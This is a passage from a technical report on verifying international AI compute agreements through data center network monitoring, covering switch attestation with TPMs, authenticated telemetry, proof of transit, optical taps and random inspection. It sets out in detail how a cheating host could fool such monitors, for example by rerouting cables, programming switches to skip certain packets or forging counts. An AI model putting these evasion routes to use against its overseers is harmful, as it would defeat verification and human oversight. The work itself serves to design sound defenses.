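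1. **Measurement.** While the switch starts, each stage hashes the next one, writes the hash *h* in a log and sends it to the TPM. The TPM holds a running value *R*, which it replaces with *H*(*R*, *h*), the hash of the old value and the new measurement together. Software can add to *R* in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice. Only a restart clears it.
2. **Challenge.** The inspector sends a new random number, called a nonce.
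3. **Signature.** The TPM signs *R* and the nonce with its attestation key. The switch returns this signed message with the log and a certificate that links the key to the switch's serial number.
4. **Comparison.** The inspector checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then recalculates *R* from the log and compares each log entry with the reference.

The log might contain these hashes, which are invented and shortened:

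| Part, in the order of starting | Log | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Operating system | a942 | a942 |
| Driver | 03bf | 03bf |
| Program for the switch chip | 5d60 | 91f7 |

The last line shows that the switch loaded a different program. The host could edit the log to read 91f7, but the inspector's calculation would no longer give the signed value of *R*. If the host sent an old answer from a day when the switch had the right program, that answer would contain the wrong nonce.

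Real TPMs have between 8 and 24 such running values, so that an update to one kind of software does not change the record of another. The early stages of startup always run in the same order, so they give one predictable value. But an operating system starts its programs in a varying order, so the inspector has to check each item in the log, which may list thousands of files.

The exchange uses almost no network capacity, and it does not delay packets because they do not pass through the TPM. Checking all 4,096 leaf switches and 2,048 spine switches in the two-tier design once an hour would require fewer than two exchanges a second.

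The last line of the log needs special care because the forwarding program runs on a separate chip, while the measurements Fedorkow and colleagues describe cover software that runs on the switch's processor. The driver would have to hash the program file every time it loads one, including when the switch is already running. Even then, the signature comes from the TPM, not the forwarding chip, so the inspector relies on the driver to load the file it hashed.

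### What a valid signature leaves open

Fedorkow and colleagues exclude a device's location and connections from their procedure, and they leave continuous checking of running software to other research. Both omissions would matter a great deal to an inspector.

| Statement about leaf 12 | Does a valid signature support it? | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| The switch with this serial number answered | Yes, if the TPM is still in its original switch | Seals and inspection |
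| It started with the agreed software | Yes, if the first measurement was honest | Trust in the code that made it |
| Its chip still runs the agreed program | Only if the driver records every load | An attested driver |
| Its tables contain the declared entries | No | Checks while the switch runs |
| It is in leaf 12's place in the network | No | A visit to match serial numbers and cables |
| All traffic from its servers crosses it | No | A search for other connections |

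The first row is vulnerable to someone moving the TPM to another switch. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that a counterfeit switch containing a stolen TPM may become indistinguishable from the real one. They advise the owner to protect the device physically, but in a treaty the owner is the party with a motive to move the TPM.

The second row depends on the code that makes the first measurement. Nothing runs before that code to measure it, so the inspector has to assume that it is correct. The manufacturer can make it hard to alter, for example by storing it in memory that nobody can rewrite, but the inspector then has to trust the manufacturer.

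The last two rows concern the building more than the switch. Suppose leaf 12 passes every check, but the host has moved the cables of 50 servers to an undeclared switch. Leaf 12 would then send accurate totals that omit those 50 servers. Attestation cannot reveal the move, so the inspector needs evidence from outside the switch, such as other measurements to compare with leaf 12's totals.

### Checking the tables while the switch runs

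Research on this problem is at an early stage. *Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* (2025), a systematic review, lists integrity checks for loaded programs and table entries among the open problems. Existing verification methods do not address an attacker who controls the programmable switch, as a treaty host does. The review also reports that changes to table entries can alter a switch's behavior without appearing in the logs of ONOS, an open-source network controller.

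Researchers at Illinois Tech, a university in Chicago, have built two kinds of prototype. One, described in Wolosewicz, Shyamkumar and Sultana's *Testbed Evaluation of an Attestation-Capable, Programmable Software Switch*, is a modified version of the standard P4 software switch. End hosts send a challenge, and the switch writes its evidence into packet headers. A malicious P4 program cannot change this evidence. The team measured the switch's throughput on two testbeds, but a software switch runs on an ordinary processor, so the results do not show how much the method would slow a chip that handles terabits per second.

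The second prototype keeps the existing switch unchanged and uses programmable network cards to query its configuration repeatedly and check the responses. This would suit a data center that cannot replace its switches, but the cards can check only what the switch reports about itself. The inspector would also need control of the cards, which normally belong to the host.

Another approach is to restrict who can change the tables. K, Panna and colleagues (2025), in *Securing In-Network Traffic Control Systems with P4Auth*, point out that the data plane accepts messages from the operating system, the drivers and neighboring switches without authenticating them. Their system uses secret keys to authenticate messages that change the data plane's state, and they built prototypes for the software switch and for Tofino. If a treaty required the inspector's approval for each change to the group table,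 a similar check could reject unapproved changes. It would protect the table only if the host could not replace the program that performs the check.

A simpler method is to use the TPM to record every change. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that designers may want to keep rare and important events, such as configuration changes, in a separate running value. If the driver added each new group table entry to that value, the host could not hide a change by reversing it later. The method suits the group table and the static forwarding tables in MRC clusters because their entries rarely need to change. It would be much less useful for a network whose switches constantly recalculate their routes.

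Data volume should not be an obstacle. A group table for 131,072 cards takes about 1 megabyte at 8 bytes per entry. If all 4,096 leaf switches sent the whole table every second, the total would be 4.3 gigabytes per second, about as much as the full set of byte counters. Sending a 32-byte hash of each table instead would reduce this to 131 kilobytes per second. Reading the table from the chip every second might strain the control plane more than sending the hash. The vendor would have to measure this on a real switch.

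The group table could be part of the P4 source, as mentioned earlier. The hash of the program would then cover the table, and most of these checks would be unnecessary. But if the host replaced 1% of the cards each year, it would need three or four new program versions a day to keep the table current. It could avoid this by giving each new card the address of the old one.

All of these methods except authentication inside the data plane rely on the driver to report the chip's real contents, so the driver is among the most important software for an inspector to review.

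### Who holds the keys

In a working TPM, the private attestation key never leaves the chip, so neither side holds it. The two sides have to decide who certifies that the key belongs to a particular switch and who signs the software that secure boot will accept.

| Who signs | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Host | It can repair and update its switches freely | It could certify a key kept outside the switch, or approve another program |
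| Vendor | Existing equipment often works this way | Its government could order it to certify a false device or sign altered software |
| Inspector | The host cannot approve a change alone | The inspector could approve a program that spies on the network or stops it |
| Host and inspector together | Neither can approve a change alone | Either can block an urgent repair |

Fedorkow and colleagues expect most buyers to rely on the manufacturer for the certificates and the reference hashes. But they let owners add their own keys, and they suggest physical inspection and programming in a secure location for owners who do not want to trust the manufacturer's keys.

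The host and the inspector could adapt this procedure by watching together, before installation, as a switch creates a new key. They would then write down the switch's serial number, sign the certificate and seal the case. The vendor could no longer certify a fake switch on its own. Both sides would still have to trust the company that made the TPM, because anyone with a copy of the private key could imitate the switch.

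Joint signatures look like the best choice for the software, provided the host can still make urgent repairs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes devices that accept an update only if enough of the named parties have approved it, with different rules for different kinds of update. A security fix might need approval from only the vendor and the host, while a change to the counting program would also need the inspector's approval.

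This distinction would be hard to maintain on a switch, because a fix to the driver could also change the totals that the driver reads. The inspector could let the host install such a fix immediately but require the source code within a few days, and treat the totals from the intervening period as unverified.

### A supply chain that neither side trusts

The safeguards described so far depend on trusting whoever made the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that there may be no organization that all parties to an international agreement would trust with a detailed view of their AI programs. There is probably no chipmaker that all parties would trust either. A switch chip has billions of transistors, and a government that suspected a hidden function could not rule it out from the chip's documentation. Harack and colleagues note that reliable control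 of hardware often requires proof that the hardware has no built-in way around the rules.

They outline what a thorough check could involve: verification in the chip factories, an unbroken record of who held each part, and design review and inspection of everything installed in the data center. They are describing the problem, not proposing a plan. Source code has a similar weakness. Fedorkow and colleagues consider insider attacks on code and build systems particularly hard to spot.

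According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it is enough for verification if nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed, even if some cheating remains possible. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes combining attestation with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can check. Aarne says CPUs, GPUs and network chips can already attest to their identity and security updates, but these functions are a patchwork, and an agreement could not require them without precise standards.

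Random inspection makes this reply stronger. In the two-tier design, 4,096 cards connect to at least 16 leaf switches in each of eight planes. A host that wanted to falsify the counts for a job of that size would have to alter about 128 of the 4,096 leaf switches. If the inspector removed 100 leaf switches at random for examination, the chance of picking at least one altered switch would be

1 − (1 − 128/4,096)^100 ≈ 96%.

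The examination might destroy the switches inspected, which are about 2.4% of the host's leaf switches. It would also have to be good enough to detect an alteration. Comparing a switch with an approved sample can reveal an added part or different firmware. It would not reveal a hidden function that the manufacturer built into every chip, because the approved sample would contain it too.

Inspection and tamper evidence therefore work best when the host buys its switches from a company outside its control and the main risk is that the host alters them later. They are much weaker when the host's own country makes the chips. The inspector would then have more reason to rely on a small, separate device with an open design, which both sides could examine far more completely than a switch chip. This device would need protection too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts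 that parts added by technicians after manufacture will need extra supply-chain security, and Harack and colleagues warn that new hardware can bring new vulnerabilities.

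## How could false or missing telemetry be detected?

Suppose leaf switch 12 reports that it sent 40 gigabytes to leaf switch 27 in the past minute. This number could mislead an inspector in three ways. Somebody may have changed it on its way to the collector, or switch 12 may have reported a false number. The number may also be correct, but the same servers may have sent another 40 gigabytes over a cable that no report covers.

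| What the inspector needs to know | What can help | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the report after the switch made it | Cryptography | The switch may have reported a false number |
| The report was true when the switch made it | An independent measurement of the same traffic | Other traffic may have used another cable |
| No traffic went unreported | Inspection of the cables | Somebody may move a cable after the visit |

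### Protecting reports in transit

A message authentication code is a short value calculated from a message and a secret key. The switch attaches the code to its measurements, and the receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation. Anyone who changes the measurements without knowing the key will almost certainly cause a mismatch.

The IETF is adding such codes to IOAM, its version of in-band telemetry. Brockners, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Protection of In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM) Data Fields*, give each switch its own key. They also chain the codes together, so a packet carries only one code however many switches it crosses. If leaf 12 is the first device to add measurements, the method works like this:

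1. Leaf 12 writes its measurements *D*₁ and a nonce *n*, a number that it never uses twice with the same key. It calculates the code *C*₁ from its key, *n*, the telemetry header and *D*₁.
2. Spine 4 adds *D*₂ and replaces *C*₁ with *C*₂, which it calculates from its own key, *n*, *C*₁ and *D*₂.
3. Leaf 27 adds *D*₃ and replaces *C*₂ with *C*₃ in the same way.
4. A validator with all three keys recalculates the chain from the measurements in the packet and compares the result with *C*₃.

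If spine 4 changed leaf 12's measurements, the validator would get a different *C*₁ and therefore a different *C*₃. The validator also rejects any nonce it has seen before, so nobody can attach old measurements to a new packet. The protection adds 32 bytes, so in the earlier example with three switches, an IOAM packet would grow by 88 bytes instead of 56.

In August 2026, IETF's *Review request* (2026) listed the draft in the queue of the RFC Editor, which prepares documents for publication, so the method was not yet a standard but was close to becoming one.

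An attacker can still remove the whole telemetry header, or delay packets to make the network look congested. The method also does not cover measurements that a switch sends straight to a collector, as in INT-XD. That is a serious gap for an inspector, who has good reasons to prefer direct reports. Each switch would have to authenticate those reports separately.

Brockners and colleagues point out that a dishonest validator can use its keys to forge measurements, so an inspector with the keys could fabricate a report and accuse the host of cheating. A digital signature would prevent this, because the inspector could check it with a public key but could not produce it.

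It also matters which part of the switch calculates the code. K and colleagues describe an attacker who installs a malicious library between the switch's operating system and its drivers. The library changes the numbers as they come out of the chip. If the operating system then calculates the code, it produces a valid code for the false numbers.

Such an attack is realistic. K and colleagues scanned a 2023 version of SONiC on a Tofino switch, found 382 known vulnerabilities in 15 of its software packages, and rated 139 of them high or critical. P4Auth, their system for authenticating messages to the data plane, therefore also calculates authentication codes for outgoing reports inside the chip and keeps the keys there. They criticize earlier systems, including secINT, for exchanging keys through switch software or links that an attacker might control.

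Brockners and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised switch can still forge its own measurements. A treaty host administers its switches, so it doesn't need a vulnerability to tamper with them, and if it is cheating, all of them are in effect compromised.

### What cryptography costs in a switch chip

Switch chips have no circuits for most cryptographic functions, so researchers have built these functions from the chips' arithmetic and tables. In *Implementing AES Encryption on Programmable Switches via Scrambled Lookup Tables*, Chen (2020) encrypted 10.92 gigabits per second on a Tofino with AES-128, a standard cipher, which is very little for a chip that forwards terabits per second. According to *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (2025), another team reached 26.24 gigabits per second on an FPGA.

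A lighter function is more practical for short reports. Yoo and Chen (2021), in *Secure Keyed Hashing on Programmable Switches*, implemented HalfSipHash, which mixes the input with a key in a series of rounds. It needs two rounds for every 4 bytes of input and four more at the end, so a 16-byte input takes 12 rounds. Each round takes four pipeline stages. Tofino can complete four rounds in one pass, two on the input side and two on the output side, so the packet has to go through the chip three times to complete all 12.

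Yoo and Chen measured 150 million codes per second for 16-byte inputs and 67 million for 32-byte inputs, but they used minimum-size packets. A full-sized RoCE packet would have to re-enter the chip twice, through ports with a total capacity of 200 gigabits per second by default. The chip could therefore authenticate about 3 million full-sized packets per second, or 3% of what a 3.2-terabit switch can forward.

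Byte counters are much easier to authenticate. The earlier design, with one counter for each pair of card port and destination leaf switch, has 131,072 counters per leaf switch. If each entry takes 16 bytes, including its identification, HalfSipHash could authenticate them all in less than a millisecond. But HalfSipHash may leave little room in the switch's pipeline for anything else. It used all 12 pipeline stages in the design described in *The Case for Accelerating BFT Protocols Using In-Network Ordering* (2022).

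HalfSipHash also has a key of only 64 bits, which is risky when the suspected forger owns an AI cluster. If each of 100,000 GPUs could test 10 billion keys per second, together they would try every key in about five hours. *P4Chaskey* (Francisco, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a 128-bit key, which is far too long to find by such a search. On Tofino 2, its function authenticates up to 16 bytes in a single pass and leaves room on the chip for other functions.

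### Proof of transit

Some related methods are meant to prove that a packet passed through every switch on its declared route. In *Proof of Transit*, a draft by Brockners, Bhandari and colleagues (2020), the packet carries a random number and a running sum. Each switch uses the random number and its own secret to calculate a value, which it adds to the sum. The destination has all the secrets, so it can calculate what the sum should be.

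Christian Huitema reviewed the draft's security for the IETF and found serious issues. Both numbers had 64 bits, which he considered small for cryptography. The calculation was also a home-made variation on Shamir's secret sharing, an established way of dividing a secret into pieces. The draft has since expired. *draft-liu-vcpot* (Liu, 2024) proposed a different method that also proves the order in which packets passed through the switches.

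*In situ Proof of Transit for Path Aware Programmable Networks* (2023) combines proof of transit with source routing. This would suit a network like MRC's, where the sender specifies the route and the inspector mainly wants to confirm that the packet followed it.

All these proofs depend on who knows the secrets. A host that knew every switch's secret could calculate the correct sum on one server without sending the packet anywhere. If the secrets were in hardware that the host could not read, a correct sum would show that the packet had reached that hardware, but it would show nothing about packets that carried no proof.

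### Checking devices against one another

Several devices handle the same packet, so their records should agree.

| Comparison | What should match | Innocent reasons for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two ends of a link | Packets sent and packets received | Damaged packets, or counters read at different moments |
| Network card and leaf switch | The card's count and the switch port's count | The devices notice a link failure at different times |
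| Input and output of one switch | Bytes in, and bytes out plus losses | The switch cut off payloads or added up a collective |
| Timing | Delay, queue occupancy and cable length | Poorly synchronized clocks |

The counts at the two ends of a link normally differ only slightly. If the two devices read their counters one microsecond apart, the totals for a busy 100-gigabit link differ by 12,500 bytes, about three full-sized packets. This error does not accumulate, because the counters are running totals. Losses are usually low too. Araujo and colleagues report that a job on 75,000 GPUs settled within a couple of minutes to well under one lost packet per second per card, which at full speed is well under one packet in 25 million. A lasting 1% gap between the two counts would therefore need an explanation.

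These comparisons are good at exposing a faulty device or an intruder who has altered only one switch. In LossRadar, for instance, switches export digests of their traffic to a controller that looks for losses. K and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters the digests can corrupt this analysis, but the attacker would have to alter them consistently to avoid creating apparent losses.

A packet from chip A to chip B, which is under a different leaf switch, is normally counted eight times: once at each chip's network card, and once at the input and output of each of three switches. A host can program all five devices to ignore packets with a certain connection number, and the eight counts will then agree but all be wrong.

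Bayes' rule shows how little the agreement is worth. It multiplies the odds that the reports are honest by

P(agreement | honest reports) / P(agreement | false reports).

If honest devices agree 99% of the time and a competent cheat's devices agree 98% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.01, so the inspector learns almost nothing from seeing the devices agree.

Matching reports from different devices would be stronger evidence if different parties controlled the devices. One of OpenAI's clusters uses both NVIDIA and Broadcom switch chips, so a host would have to falsify reports from two quite different systems. That is more work, but the host still administers both.

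### Switches that looked healthy but stopped forwarding

Reports can also be false by accident. Araujo and colleagues cite a three-month study of 180,000 data center switches, which attributed 17% of switch failures to software bugs. In their own clusters, they saw switches that had stopped forwarding packets even though their control plane and links appeared to be working.

During the training job on 75,000 GPUs, operators had to restart four spine switches. In one case, the switch stayed up but stopped forwarding packets. The failure affected about a quarter of the job's connections, and around 580,000 packets were lost. Automated monitoring detected it and restarted the switch, which was forwarding normally again within two minutes. The network cards had already moved their traffic to other routes, so the job slowed only briefly.

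An inspector who relied on the control plane's status in such a case would have believed the switch was carrying traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft detect these faults with Clustermapper, a program that runs on every server and sends test packets through the network. Together, the servers probe every link once per millisecond.

Clustermapper uses the same source routing as MRC. The sender writes a route into the probe that leads to a switch and back to the same server:

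1. Each server probes the leaf switches to which it is directly connected. Depending on the cluster, there are 16 or 32 of them, one for each port on its four network cards.
2. It also probes some of the spine switches by way of a leaf switch.
3. If the leaf probes return and the spine probes do not, the problem is beyond the link between the server and the leaf. By comparing probes, Clustermapper can identify the faulty link or switch.

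An ordinary ping to a switch goes to the control plane, which can answer only a limited number. A source-routed probe stays in the data plane, which treats it like any other packet, and it doesn't need a second server to reply. Sending one 100-byte probe per millisecond would use only 0.0008% of a 100-gigabit link's capacity.

### What probes could show an inspector

Clustermapper runs on the host's servers, so the host could invent its results. An inspector would need to attach a separate device to the network and send probes from it. Those probes could confirm that a declared route works and that the switches' static tables send packets where the host says they do.

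They could also reveal some detours. In tests by Araujo and colleagues, a tiny message between two cards under the same leaf switch took 5.09 microseconds, and one that went through a spine switch took 6.54. The second route had two more switches, so each switch and its cable added about 0.7 microseconds. An inspector could take the shortest of many measurements, to remove most of the queueing delay, and check whether it fits the declared route. A device that only copied the packets would add no noticeable delay.

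Hidden traffic is much harder to find, because probes test whether the network can forward a packet and don't directly show what else it is forwarding. If a port's counters showed little traffic but probes often waited several microseconds, unreported packets might be filling the queue. The host could prevent these delays by prioritizing the probes, as mentioned earlier, or by sending its hidden traffic slowly enough to keep the queue short. Probes also can't reach a cable that connects two undeclared devices.

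### Optical taps on random links

The inspector needs some measurements that do not come from the host's equipment. Passive optical taps can supply traffic to the inspector's own recorder, which can count bytes, read addresses and note times. The inspector can then compare these measurements with the switch's report for the same link.

The inspector has to check only a small share of the links in this way. If the host misreports 1% of its links, 300 random checks find at least one false report with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This is the same formula as for random demands on the gateway's records. The table applies it to the two-tier network with 131,072 cards, assuming that the host misreports every link of the cards in a hidden job.

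| Cards in the hidden job | Share of card links misreported | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.1% | 99.99% | 95 |
| 1,311 | 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 256 | 0.2% | 44% | 1,533 |

The calculation holds only under certain conditions. First, the host must commit to its reports before it learns which links the inspector is checking. Otherwise it could report the truth for those links and lie about the rest. If the inspector receives all the counters anyway, the reports themselves are the commitment. A host that wants to keep the counters private can send a hash of each one and later reveal only those the inspector selects. It should append a random number to each counter before hashing it, because a byte count has few plausible values and the inspector could otherwise find it by trying them all.

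Second, the tap must have recorded the link during the period in question. An inspector who picks a link on Tuesday cannot install a tap to check Monday's report. One solution is to record a byte count on every link and choose afterwards which counts to compare with the telemetry, but this needs a receiver for each fiber.

Cankaya proposes a cheaper design in which every link has a passive splitter and an optical switch connects one splitter at a time to a recorder, in random order. If the host cannot see which link is connected, the inspector can choose the links in advance and disclose the choice after the host has committed. This protects the check as well as choosing later would.

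Third, the inspector has to spread the checks over time as well as over links. Suppose the host misreports 1% of its links for only one hour a day, and each check covers one random hour. A single check has a 0.04% chance of finding a false report, and 300 checks have a 12% chance. The inspector would need about 7,200 checks for a 95% chance.

The comparison must also be strict. If the inspector ignored differences of up to 0.1% of a card's 800-gigabit capacity, the host could hide 0.8 gigabits per second per card. That is far more than the 3 megabits per second or so that each card needed in the earlier example of training with little communication. Losses in a working network are low enough to allow a much tighter limit. The inspector can also compare addresses, since even a few packets to an undeclared partner would contradict the host's report.

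If the recorder hashes packets instead of counting them, both sides have to agree on what to hash. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists several options, from the entire Ethernet packet to the payload alone. In an MRC cluster, a hash of the entire packet would change at every switch, because each switch removes its own number from the address. A hash of the payload would stay the same along the route. It would also be easier to check later, because hosts rarely keep old packet headers.

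### Unreported cables

Taps and telemetry cover only the links on the inspector's map, so neither would reveal the cables that the host moved to an undeclared switch in the earlier example. Cankaya therefore requires all traffic entering or leaving a server to pass through at least one tap, and only an inspection of the wiring can confirm that it does.

The inspector would have to trace the cable from each server port to its other end and block the unused ports. These checks would include the storage and management networks, which could also carry gradients if they were fast enough. Tracing is easier where the host keeps these networks physically separate, because there are fewer routes to check. Cankaya also considers a cable's position more reliable evidence than the addresses in packets, which the host's software writes.

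At the start of a large training job on an MRC cluster, operators make sure that all ports of every participating network card work. A card that used only seven of its eight ports in the declared network would therefore be worth inspecting in person, because the eighth port could provide 100 gigabits per second to a hidden network.

Random visits can limit the inspection work, but a host with advance notice could put a cable back before the inspector arrived. Seals and cameras would have to cover the time between visits. They would also record many legitimate changes, since large clusters constantly need repairs. Araujo and colleagues mention that technicians who repair one link sometimes disturb its neighbors.

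Accidental signals through the air are a minor concern. Cankaya cites laboratory demonstrations in which radio emissions from a computer's memory carried about 1,000 bits per second over three meters. Even the example of low-communication training needed 840,000 times that rate for each group of chips. A purpose-built radio link could be much faster, so the inspector would also have to look for transmitters or, as Cankaya suggests, jam radio signals inside the building.

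### Telemetry, taps and modified switch chips

Cankaya's estimates from April 2026 put the cost of taps at a small part of a data center's total cost:

| Traffic | Method | Upfront cost, as a share of the data center |
|---|---|---|
| In and out of the building | Record everything | Less than 0.01% |
| Storage | Hash everything | About 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Between AI chips, optical links only | Random samples | About 0.2 to 1.5% |

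The cost of monitoring traffic between chips depends on which links the inspector taps. Links between units of 256 GPUs are the cheapest to tap. For each unit, which itself costs about $12 million, Cankaya budgets about $25,000 for the splitters, an optical switch and a recorder that captures 0.01% of the traffic. These estimates cover materials but not physical security, which may be expensive.

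Similar recorders already work in places where some monitored parties want to hide their behavior. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of them to record trading traffic with precise timestamps.

However, a tap that diverts 10% of the light weakens the link's signal by about 0.5 decibels, and Cankaya infers from Meta's measurements of its own optical links that this would noticeably increase failures. An MRC network would probably tolerate additional failures between leaf and spine switches well. It is more vulnerable to failures on the links to the network cards, which are also the most informative links to tap.

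Some fibers are hard to tap. The multimode fiber common on short links leaves too little spare light unless the cabling is very direct. Google's TPU pods send light in both directions through the same fiber, and the components that make this possible use up most of the spare light. The supply of optical switches is another obstacle. The world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15 million NVIDIA H100s and would need about 58,600 switches, at one for every 256 GPUs. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023.

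Copper cables cannot be split passively. The inspector could insert a retimer, a chip that reads and retransmits the signal, but current models add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each time the signal passes through. The Tapswitch that Cankaya considers would avoid this delay by copying packets inside the switch chip, where they are already in digital form. Cankaya expects the extra circuits to be about as complex as those that chipmakers routinely add for testing. Either approach would take at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin.

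| | Switch telemetry | Optical taps | Tapswitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every port of a declared switch with suitable functions | Optical links with enough spare light | Copper and optical links of the modified switch |
| Evidence | Byte counts, routes, delays and queues | Packets, from which the inspector can derive byte counts | Samples of packets |
| Cost | Mostly software and checks of the switch | Up to about 1.5% of the data center | A new chip; no published price |
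| Trust | The host's switch and its vendor | The inspector's recorder and the seals on the cables | The switch vendor |

In the scale-out network, the switches can count all the traffic, and a few recorders behind many splitters can test whether the counts are accurate. The Tapswitch is less suitable for this test because the same chip would produce both the counts and the sampled copies of packets. A vendor could design the chip to leave the same packets out of both.

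Inside a copper-connected rack, the inspector would be unable to independently measure the traffic between chips. Cankaya expects that one of NVIDIA's planned 576-GPU racks could train a model comparable to today's frontier models by itself. For such a rack, the inspector would have to rely on the vendor's telemetry, taps on the storage and outside connections, and signals such as electric power use.

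## Why would a host accept an inspector's program in its network?

The checks described so far protect the inspector from a dishonest host. Even an honest host has three reasons to refuse an inspector's program:

- The program could slow or stop an expensive training run.
- Its reports could disclose trade secrets, such as how the host divides a model among chips or how busy its customers are.
- It could carry hidden messages to the inspector, or give the inspector's government a way into the network.

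### The risk of an outage

On December 11, 2024, engineers at OpenAI rolled out a new telemetry service, and all the company's products failed or slowed down for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that the service made every server send demanding requests to the software that manages its cluster. Each request took more work to process in a larger cluster, and a trial on a smaller cluster had revealed no problem. The engineers found the cause within minutes but could not remove the service, because removing it required the overloaded management software.

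The outage did not involve switches, but an inspector's program would also run on thousands of devices, and a trial on a few could miss the same kind of fault. At Cankaya's figure of $12 million for 256 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs about $4.7 billion. If the host spreads that cost over four years, an outage of the same length would waste almost $600,000 of hardware time and lose any training done since the last saved copy.

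On a switch chip, the inspector's code also shares hardware with the host's forwarding code. This sharing is harder to manage than on an ordinary processor, as *Isolation Mechanisms for High-Speed Packet-Processing Pipelines* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) explains. An operating system lets programs take turns on a processor and keeps them out of each other's memory. A switch pipeline processes packets continuously in all its stages, so programs have to divide its tables, memory and arithmetic units among themselves. On Tofino, where the two sides have to merge their code, a mistake in the inspector's part could misdirect the host's packets.

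Slow code is less of a concern on such a pipeline, because a program that cannot keep up with the traffic does not compile. Loading a program is more disruptive. Wang and colleagues report that any change to a program on Tofino requires resetting the whole switch, which interrupts traffic for 50 milliseconds even with the fast method. In the earlier example with 20,000 tokens between exchanges, a training step took 0.34 seconds, so a reset would lengthen one step by about 15% if the connections survived it. A host could tolerate this if it chose when the reset happened.

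Telemetry inside packets uses bandwidth for as long as it runs. Ben Basat and colleagues studied a network with 1,500-byte packets at 70% load. Adding 48 bytes (3.2%) to each packet lengthened the average transfer time by 10%, and adding 108 bytes (7.2%) lengthened it by 25%. Transfer times grew by a larger percentage than the packets did because a busy network has little spare capacity. Counters inside the switch avoid this slowdown because they leave the packets unchanged.

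### What the host could give away

Jiang and colleagues built a system that infers customers' private job details from switch records, and it has been in regular use since October 2024. An inspector with the same records could also infer those details.

Byte counts can also reveal how much business a host has. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chatbot sends each token in a message of about 200 bytes. If 0.4 gigabits per second left a group of 256 GPUs, an inspector could infer that the group was producing about 250,000 tokens per second, or roughly half its capacity.

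A way into the network would be even more dangerous. On commercial programmable switches, ordinary packets cannot change the program, because new settings arrive over a separate connection from the switch's processor. An attacker would have to take over that processor or hide an exception in the approved code, such as an instruction to drop all traffic after a certain packet arrives. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people discussed AI verification. They stressed that monitoring equipment must not create new opportunities for attack.

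### Keeping the program away from the host's traffic

The simplest protection is a short program that both sides review, compile and then leave unchanged. If both states run the same program in their own data centers, each has a reason not to hide a flaw in it, although either might still be tempted to hide one that only it knows how to trigger. Review can also miss bugs. The testing tool in *Towards Runtime Verification of Programmable Switches* can repair some of them automatically, but a treaty would have to forbid that, because the repaired program would no longer be the approved one.

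A chip could also enforce a separation between the two sides' code. Wang and colleagues designed a pipeline called Menshen for this purpose:

1. Each program gets its own share of the tables and memory.
2. Some units are too scarce to divide. For these, the chip stores separate settings for each program and applies the right ones to each packet.
3. The compiler rejects any program that changes shared statistics or sends packets through the pipeline again, which would take capacity from the others.

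In a test on an FPGA, three programs shared a 10-gigabit link, and two kept their full throughput while the team replaced the third. The team estimates that isolation would make a switch chip about 6% larger, but has not built such a chip.

Menshen would need changes for use in a treaty. It normally assigns each packet to one owner's program, but the inspector's program has to read packets that the host's program forwards. A suitable version would let the inspector's code read headers but prevent it from changing them, choosing a port or dropping packets. The ban on repeated passes through the chip would also exclude the HalfSipHash design described earlier, which needs three.

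Researchers have already changed part of a running program on a real switch without interrupting service. *Runtime Programmable Switches* (2022) presents the method, FlexCore, which runs on NVIDIA's Spectrum-2, an older relative of the switches in today's AI clusters. NVIDIA's *Resource Transmutable Network Processing ASIC* (2023) describes removing a monitoring module from a Spectrum switch once it is no longer needed, but lists guarantees of consistent behavior as future work.

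A large update can pass through unsafe intermediate states. To reduce this risk, *FlexPlan* (Qiu, Beckett and Chen, 2023) presents a tool that plans the update in steps and checks each intermediate program against a specification. A host could specify that every server must stay reachable, and then approve the complete plan in advance.

### Limits, approvals and failures

A leaf switch that reported all its byte counters once a second would send about 8.4 megabits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second would therefore be enough for the reports and would protect the network from a flood of them. However, 4,096 leaf switches sending at that limit could together transmit a one-terabyte model in just over three minutes. To protect the host's secrets, the two sides would also have to agree on fixed fields, a fixed length and fixed sending times for the reports.

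The host should approve every update and install it on a few switches first. After its outage, OpenAI planned more gradual rollouts and an emergency route to its management software. A host similarly needs a way to remove the inspector's program without the inspector's help, over a connection the program cannot block.

If monitoring fails, the switch should keep forwarding packets and the collector should record the gap. The inspector would treat that period as unverified and rely on other evidence, such as optical taps. This keeps monitoring failures from interrupting training, but a host could cause them deliberately. Both sides would have to agree on a normal failure rate and investigate unusual patterns. For example, a job on 4,096 cards in the two-tier network uses at least 128 leaf switches, and simultaneous gaps on all of them would be hard to explain by chance.

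| Protection | What exists | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, reviewed code | A computer-checked proof for a sampling program on Tofino | Joint review by rival states |
| Isolation from forwarding | FPGA prototypes | A commercial chip that isolates an inspector's code |
| Updates without interruption | A prototype on Spectrum-2 | Use in a large AI cluster |
| Coarse reports | Byte counters on many switches | A treaty format |
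| Rate limits | A common switch function | Content limits that stop hidden messages |
| Host approval of updates | Signed software and secure boot | Approval by host and inspector together |
| Safe response to failure | Automatic restarts of faulty switches | Agreed rules for gaps in the reports |

### How both sides can watch one fiber

The host also needs to check what the inspector's equipment sends out of the building. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for a data center's outside traffic, which they call the Secure Gateway Device, offers a method that requires neither side to trust the other's processors:

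1. The inspector's processor computes hashes of the traffic and sends them out through a fiber.
2. A passive splitter gives the host a copy of everything in that fiber. The host computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and looks for differences or additions.
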